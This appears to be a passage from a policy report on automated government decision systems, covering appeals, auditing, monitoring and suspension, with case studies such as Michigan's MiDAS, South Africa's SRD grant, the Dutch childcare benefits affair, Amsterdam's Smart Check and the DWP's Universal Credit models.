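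The new route has advantages over a general override, because a small central team can apply one standard across the country and will see patterns that no single assessor could. But its effect depends on how many cases the team can handle. Suppose the tool makes 200,000 assessments a year and gets 5 per cent wrong, affecting 10,000 people. If the team corrects 1,000 cases a year and makes no mistakes, the error rate falls only from 5 to 4.5 per cent. "Exceptional" is also a poor test for someone like the man with impaired sight, because thousands of people may have sight or memory problems that make their other answers misleading. Escalation also adds a wait, and the official who decides will not have visited the home.

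In late November the Senate committee recommended letting clinicians override the algorithms, according to Cedar News' *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026). Yesil Science's *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (2026) describes this as a call for immediate legislation in an interim report, and notes that an override would not fix the scoring that produced the wrong results.

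The government could do both by handling each kind of error differently. Assessors could change a level themselves when they record a relevant fact that the questionnaire missed. If the tool had the facts but weighed them badly, they could send the case to the department. Independent clinicians would assess a random sample of all cases, overridden or not, without seeing the tool's answer. After a few months the government would know roughly how often the tool is wrong and whether more than half of the overrides are right. It could then widen or narrow the assessors' power using evidence it lacked when it removed the override.

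## Notice, appeal, monitoring and withdrawal

An assessor with the power to correct a wrong decision still has to find out that it is wrong. Often only the person who received the decision can tell her, and that person may not know that software was involved, which facts it used or whom to ask. An agency that automates decisions therefore has to make it possible for people to contest them. It also has to look for mistakes that nobody contests, and be ready to switch the system off if it finds too many.

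### What a person needs to contest a decision

Due process is the constitutional requirement that the state give people notice and a chance to be heard before it takes something from them, such as a benefit. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the American law professor Danielle Citron argued that automation weakens both protections, because a computer-generated letter may not explain the result and the official who hears the appeal may assume that the computer is right. She proposed that every system keep an audit trail, a record of the facts and rules behind each decision. She also wanted agencies to teach hearing officers about automation bias and require them to explain in detail any reliance on the system's answer.

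American courts decide how much procedural protection a person is due partly by weighing its cost against its benefit. Citron argued that they should count the benefit to everyone the system judges. Suppose an expert would charge $20,000 to examine an agency's software, and the claimant is disputing $2,000. The examination would cost ten times what that claimant could recover, but if the same fault affects 500 people with $2,000 each in dispute, $1 million is at stake.

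CPAG's *You reap what you code* (2023), a study of Universal Credit by a British anti-poverty charity, sets out similar requirements. Claimants need to know the rules, how the department applied them and how to challenge the result. They also need a chance to put their case at each stage and access to an independent tribunal. If Mrs Dale's council allocated her four hours of care without a visit, its letter could meet these needs as follows.

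| What she needs | Wording in her letter |
|---|---|
| Notice | Software calculated your hours. No official has reviewed them. |
| Facts | You scored 2 for washing, 1 for dressing, 2 for cooking, 1 for moving about and 1 for medicines. Another adult lives with you. |
| Rule | A score of 6 to 8 gives eight hours a week, halved if another adult lives in the home. |
| Reason specific to her | You would have received eight hours, but we halved them because your son lives with you. |
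| Time to answer | You have one month to reply. Your care will start now. |
| Reviewer with power | This official can visit you and award any number of hours. |

The specific reason is the most useful part. A letter that told Mrs Dale only that the council had considered her needs under its policy would give her nothing to dispute. Once she knows that she was given four fewer hours because of her son's presence, she can reply that he is asleep when she needs to wash. If the council were cutting care she already received, it should also keep her existing hours in place until it had considered her reply.

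Good evidence doesn't help, however, if nobody will look at it. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *What if the computer is wrong?* (2025) describes Mr D, who was in Australia on a temporary visa while he sought protection. One division of a tribunal ruled in his favour and sent his case back to the Department of Home Affairs. A second division then found that it had no jurisdiction over him because the first had already dealt with the matter. The department recorded the second finding but not the reason for it, and software cancelled his visa.

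His lawyer sent the department the tribunal's decision, which proved the mistake. The department told Mr D to apply for a new visa, then wrongly rejected two applications. It also told him that nobody could review a decision once the department had made it. His employer suspended him, and the family had no income for more than two months. When the department finally issued a visa, it neither explained the error nor apologised. It later accepted all six of the Ombudsman's recommendations, including a review of why the correction took so long.

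### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment system, MiDAS, failed on almost every line of the table above. After its launch in October 2013, it compared people's claims with employers' records and treated discrepancies as possible fraud. It also averaged earnings over a period, as Robodebt did, so it could find a discrepancy where none existed. According to the federal appeals court's opinion in *Cahoo v SAS Analytics* (2019), the system then sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire that did not explain the basis of the suspicion, and anyone who did not answer within ten days could automatically be found to have committed fraud.

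Many of the people accused had stopped claiming long before, so the questionnaires went to old addresses or to online accounts they no longer checked. The state demanded repayment plus a penalty of four times the supposed overpayment, so someone accused of taking $2,000 could owe $10,000 before interest. It could collect the money from wages and tax refunds. Some people first learned of the accusation when it did, after the deadline for an ordinary appeal had passed.

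The agency later reviewed 22,427 fraud findings that the software had made alone and concluded that 20,965 (93 per cent) were wrong. It also reviewed findings in which staff had taken some part, and about 44 per cent of those were wrong. The two groups may have contained different kinds of case, so the gap does not measure how much the staff helped. But with an error rate that high even when staff took part, the agency also had a problem with its questionnaires and its definition of fraud.

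Repairing the harm took far longer than causing it. The agency stopped automatic fraud findings in 2015 and finished its main review in 2017, by which time it had refunded about $21 million. People who had lost homes or gone bankrupt also sued for damages in 2015, but the state fought the case until Michigan's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that they could claim them. A court gave final approval to a $20 million settlement in January 2024, more than ten years after the system's launch.

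### South Africa's relief grant

An agency can offer an appeal that is almost certain to fail. South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 a month (about US$23) to adults aged 18 to 59 who have less than R624 a month. From April 2022, people could apply only online. The social security agency, SASSA, checked applicants against government databases, such as those for tax, unemployment insurance and student aid, and looked at the money entering their bank accounts. Until a High Court ruling, the regulations barred people who appealed from submitting new evidence.

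Suppose a woman with no income receives R700 from her brother to buy their mother's medicine. The bank check counts the deposit as income, so she is refused the grant. She appeals but has no way to explain what the money was for, so the reviewer sees the same R700 and refuses her again. allAfrica's *South Africa* (2026) reports that, according to the groups challenging the system, 99 per cent of appeals failed. Appeals that repeated the original mistakes would also produce a high failure rate, so the figure is weaker evidence than usual that the original decisions were good.

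The High Court in Pretoria ruled in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (Twala, 2025) that much of this was unconstitutional. Both sides accepted that the databases were unreliable, because people stayed on them after their circumstances had changed. The government also conceded that the appeal was too narrow. Judge Twala struck down the database and bank checks, allowed new evidence on appeal and ordered SASSA to accept applications at its offices. He held that "income" meant regular money from work, business or investments, which would exclude the R700. But he found nothing wrong with asking applicants how they supported themselves.

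Twala went further and found that the government had used the checks to keep eligible people out and save money. Approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million when the new rules began. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) attributes the fall to the digital process, but the new rules also lowered the income limit, so automation probably caused only part of it. No one knows exactly how many eligible people the databases excluded. A research unit estimated that they wrongly rejected 35 per cent, or 4.5 million people, but it based this on the age of the unemployment data and how often people change jobs, and nobody had checked a random sample of refusals.

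The government appealed. At the hearing on 25 August 2026, its lawyers argued that having officials process about 15 million people would cause "administrative paralysis" (Damons, 2026, in *South Africa*). They admitted that outdated records could wrongly exclude people, but said those people could appeal and have the information corrected.

Scale is a good argument against having a person check everybody, but a much weaker one against giving people a real appeal. At five minutes each, checking 15 million people every month would need nearly 9,000 full-time officials. If 300,000 people a month disputed a refusal and each dispute took 20 minutes, SASSA would need about 700. The grants themselves would be the larger expense, since the government told the High Court that a narrower definition of income could add as much as R60 billion a year to their cost.

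Damons (2026) reports in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* that the appeal court had not ruled by 25 November. About 8 million people receive the SRD grant, and the government has postponed its plan for a permanent replacement until the court rules.

### Finding the errors that nobody appeals

Even a fair appeal reveals only some of an agency's mistakes. The number of corrections it produces is:

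corrections = decisions × share wrong × share of wronged people who appeal × share of those who win

Suppose an agency makes 100,000 decisions and gets 5 per cent wrong, which affects 5,000 people. If a tenth of them appeal and 60 per cent of those win, the agency corrects 300 decisions. A manager who used appeals to measure accuracy would report an error rate of 0.3 per cent. That figure would stay the same if the number of errors doubled while the share of people who appealed halved, perhaps because the agency had closed its telephone line.

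Appeals also reveal only the errors that hurt claimants, because a person who receives too much has no reason to complain. An agency needs to audit random samples of both approvals and refusals, with an official deciding each case again without seeing the system's answer. Suppose the agency approves 80,000 claims and refuses 20,000, and audits 400 of each.

| | Decisions | Audited | Found wrong | Estimated error rate | Likely range |
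|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approvals | 80,000 | 400 | 8 | 2% | 1–4% |
| Refusals | 20,000 | 400 | 60 | 15% | 12–19% |

The audit found errors in 68 of 800 cases, or 8.5 per cent, but this overstates the overall error rate because refusals make up half the sample and only a fifth of all decisions. Weighting approvals and refusals by their true shares gives 80% × 2% + 20% × 15% = 4.6 per cent. The separate rates are more useful than the total. An audit of approvals alone would have found an error rate of only 2 per cent and missed the roughly 3,000 people this agency wrongly refuses.

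Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) already audits benefits by statistical sampling. According to the National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026), the sampling covered benefits that made up 91 per cent of spending in 2025–26. The department estimated that official error caused £1.1 billion in overpayments and £1.2 billion in underpayments, so a search for overpayments alone would have missed more than half of official error by value. Any such sample also has to include refused claims, because a sample of payments leaves out people who wrongly receive nothing.

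An audit also needs a rule for deciding who caused an error, because an agency that decides this for itself can reduce the errors counted against it without correcting any. The department sometimes blames claimants for failing to declare income from other benefits, even though its own records show that income. The National Audit Office thinks these mistakes, worth £62 million, should count as official error.

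### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

An accurate audit of software can still miss the main cause of harm, as the Dutch childcare benefits affair shows. The Dutch tax authority paid parents a benefit in advance towards childcare costs and could reclaim it later. From 2013 it used a predictive score to choose which applications to check. The model learned from past applications that officials had judged correct or incorrect. Officials then examined the highest-scoring applications by hand. For some years one input was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found in 2020 that this was unlawful and discriminatory. Computer Weekly's *Everything, everywhere, all at once* adds that the algorithm disproportionately flagged low-income and ethnic minority families.

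The score affected who faced a check. How much a family lost depended on the law and on how the tax authority and the courts read it. Parents had to pay part of the childcare bill themselves, and if they could not prove they had paid their full share, the authority reclaimed the whole year's benefit. A mother who had received €10,000 and could not account for the last €300 of her share could owe the full €10,000. The country's highest administrative court accepted this all-or-nothing reading until October 2019, when it ruled that the authority could reclaim a proportionate amount.

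Officials' own decisions also caused harm. A team that pursued suspected fraud by childminding agencies stopped benefits for whole groups of parents, including about 300 connected with a single agency in Eindhoven. It assumed that most of them were guilty before looking at their individual cases. Officials classed many parents as having acted deliberately or with gross negligence, which denied them an ordinary repayment plan. In 2017 one of the tax authority's lawyers advised that it had treated the Eindhoven parents unlawfully and should compensate them, but her superiors did not act. A parliamentary inquiry's report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice", 2020), blamed ministers, parliament and the administrative courts as well as the tax authority.

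The affair is strong evidence against using nationality to select people for checks, but weaker evidence that software caused most of the losses. Even if the score had been perfectly fair, the same repayment rule would still have ruined families, though different ones. If the government had instead made repayment proportionate and kept the biased score, foreign parents would still have been singled out for checks, which is a serious wrong, but a missing €300 would not have cost anyone €10,000. The Eindhoven parents came under suspicion because of their childminding agency, so a better algorithm might not have helped them.

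The government resigned over the affair in January 2021. It promised at least €30,000 to each parent it recognised as a victim, and has since recognised more than 40,000 parents. It first set aside about €500 million for redress, but later estimates exceeded €5 billion. Much of the work was slow because officials had to reconstruct old files before they could tell a parent what had happened. A proper audit trail would have made this easier.

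### Amsterdam tests a model and stops

Amsterdam tried to build a welfare model without repeating these mistakes. Its Smart Check system scored welfare applications and recommended some for investigation by caseworkers. A 2025 investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw reconstructed the experiment. The city chose a model whose workings its staff could inspect, gave it 15 characteristics and left out nationality and gender. It trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations.

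Leaving out nationality did not remove the bias. In tests, the model wrongly flagged applicants with a migration background more often than others, probably because other characteristics were related to nationality. The city responded by reweighting the training data, which means making some past cases count for more than others. In one common version of the method:

weight = number of cases expected if group and result were unrelated ÷ actual number

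Suppose the data contain 1,000 investigations, of which 400 concerned migrants, and investigators found a problem in 400 cases overall.

| Group and result | Actual cases | Expected cases | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Migrants, problem found | 200 | 160 | 0.8 |
| Migrants, no problem | 200 | 240 | 1.2 |
| Others, problem found | 200 | 240 | 1.2 |
| Others, no problem | 400 | 360 | 0.9 |

Investigators had found problems with half of the migrants and a third of the others. Reweighting makes the rate 40 per cent for both groups, so the model is less likely to treat features associated with migrants as signs of a problem. Amsterdam's tests showed that reweighting greatly reduced the difference in wrongful flags.

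In 2023 the city tried the model on about 1,600 real applications. The bias returned in a different form, and the model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch citizens and women. It also recommended more investigations than expected and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications with problems. The city ended the project that November, after spending roughly €500,000.

Some of the new bias may have been due to chance, since a pilot of that size includes few wrongful flags in each group. Reweighting also balances only past cases, which caseworkers had selected, and new applicants may differ from those. Whatever the cause, the city had no good reason to use a model that was no more effective than its staff and no longer demonstrably fair. Stopping was also easy, because caseworkers were still doing the job. They may be biased too, and Amsterdam would have to audit their choices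 in the same way to find out.

### Britain's test on Universal Credit

Britain is now running a similar test but has made less information about it public. Under a programme called Targeted Case Review, DWP staff check existing Universal Credit claims that may be incorrect. Parallel Parliament's *Universal Credit* (2024) records a minister saying in December 2024 that the department did not use algorithmic risk scores to choose these claims. By November 2026 the department was testing an AI model that uses such scores to choose them, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). The department says staff will make all the decisions.

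In October the MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation each year, how many of those referrals officials had upheld, and how the results differed between groups. The department replied, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), that it does not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", and gave none of the figures. The answer is consistent with the test, because a case review is not a fraud investigation and a member of staff handles the case before any such investigation. But a claimant whom the model selects still has to produce evidence, and Parliament cannot tell whether the model selects the right people.

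An older DWP model gives some idea of what to expect. Since 2022 the department has used machine learning to flag suspicious requests for Universal Credit advances, which are early payments to people waiting for their first benefit. The National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error* reports that the model was about three times as good at identifying fraud risk as a randomised control group. Amsterdam's project shows why comparing a model with a control group matters. Most flags can still be wrong, because fraud is rare. If a random check found fraud in 2 of every 100 requests, about 6 of every 100 requests the model flagged would be fraudulent.

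The advances model also referred people aged 45 and over and non-UK nationals too often. An earlier internal analysis, described in Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*, had found disparities for every protected characteristic it examined. The model has saved little money. DWP told MPs in a letter that it had directly saved less than £5 million in three years, by identifying about 7,000 requests that staff then rejected. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the department paid 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion in 2024–25 alone. DWP also said in the letter that wider improvements in its controls had prevented much more fraud. But the department has no formal programme of random checks to measure fraud in advances, as Beyond the Vote (2026) notes, and its estimate of that fraud for 2024–25 ranges from nothing to £60 million.

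The new model may still work, and a limited test before wider use is the right way to find out. To make the test informative, the department could keep reviewing a random group of claims alongside those the model selects, and publish the share of claims in each group that staff changed, broken down by claimants' age and nationality. It should count underpayments as well as overpayments, and announce in advance what result would make it stop.

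### A monitoring plan

Suppose Mrs Dale's council uses software to make 5,000 care decisions a year, of which 4,000 grant or maintain care and 1,000 refuse or reduce it. Each month the council picks 25 decisions of each kind at random, and an assessor who has not seen the software's answer visits the people affected. The software's decision counts as an error if it falls outside the range of hours that the law would allow. At £120 a visit, the 600 audits cost £72,000 a year, which the council should include in the business case.

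| Measure | Source | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals and reductions | 75 audits a quarter | 8 or more errors | Suspend all automatic refusals and reductions |
| Awards that are too high | 75 audits a quarter | 8 or more errors | Find the cause within a month; keep paying meanwhile |
| Differences between groups | A year's audits and all appeals | One group's error rate clearly higher | Audit 200 more cases from that group |
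| Repeated faults | Appeals, overrides and complaints | The same fault in 3 cases | Search every file for it and pause similar decisions |
| Effects of an update | 200 fixed test cases | Any result changes without explanation | Keep the old version |
| Time to correct an error | Case log | A person without needed care for 5 working days | Restore care until an official decides |

The council has to allow for chance when it sets its triggers. If 5 per cent of refusals are wrong, which it might tolerate for a while, a quarterly sample of 75 would contain eight or more errors only about once in 30 quarters. If 15 per cent are wrong, the sample would contain eight or more about nine times in ten. A trigger of four errors would catch problems sooner, but it would suspend an acceptable system about every other quarter, and managers would soon learn to ignore it.

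Quarterly audits are too slow for some faults. If the software began to misread every form from one hospital, the random sample might include only one or two of them. Appeals measure the error rate poorly, but they are useful here because a single good appeal can identify a fault that affects hundreds of people. When Mrs Dale explains her son's night shifts, the council should correct her hours and then look for everyone else whose care it halved because of a relative who works nights. It can do this only if it has kept the logs that its contract should require.

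The power to suspend the system should belong to someone whose budget does not depend on the savings. In this council, the director of adult care would have to suspend it once an audit reached the trigger. If she did not do so within two working days, the council's auditor could. Only the elected members could restart the system, after seeing a new audit of the corrected version. The supplier would have no say, and the contract would have to allow suspension without penalty. Suspension would stop only refusals and reductions, so nobody would lose care because of it.

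The council also needs enough people to take the work back. If it suspended the system, they would have to decide about 1,000 refusals and reductions a year. At two and a half hours each, these would take 2,500 hours, or the time of one or two full-time assessors. If the council had to withdraw the system completely, all 5,000 decisions would take 12,500 hours a year, or the time of about seven assessors. The 600 audits take only 1,500 hours, less than one assessor's time. If the council kept a single assessor to do them all, it would have only one person practised at the work when a complete withdrawal required seven, and most applicants would wait more than a year unless it quickly found more assessors. It could instead divide the audits among eight or more social workers who also do other jobs, so that each assesses about 75 people a year without the software. Once a year it could switch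 the system off for a week and have them decide every case that arrives, which would show how long the queue becomes and whether they can still do the work.
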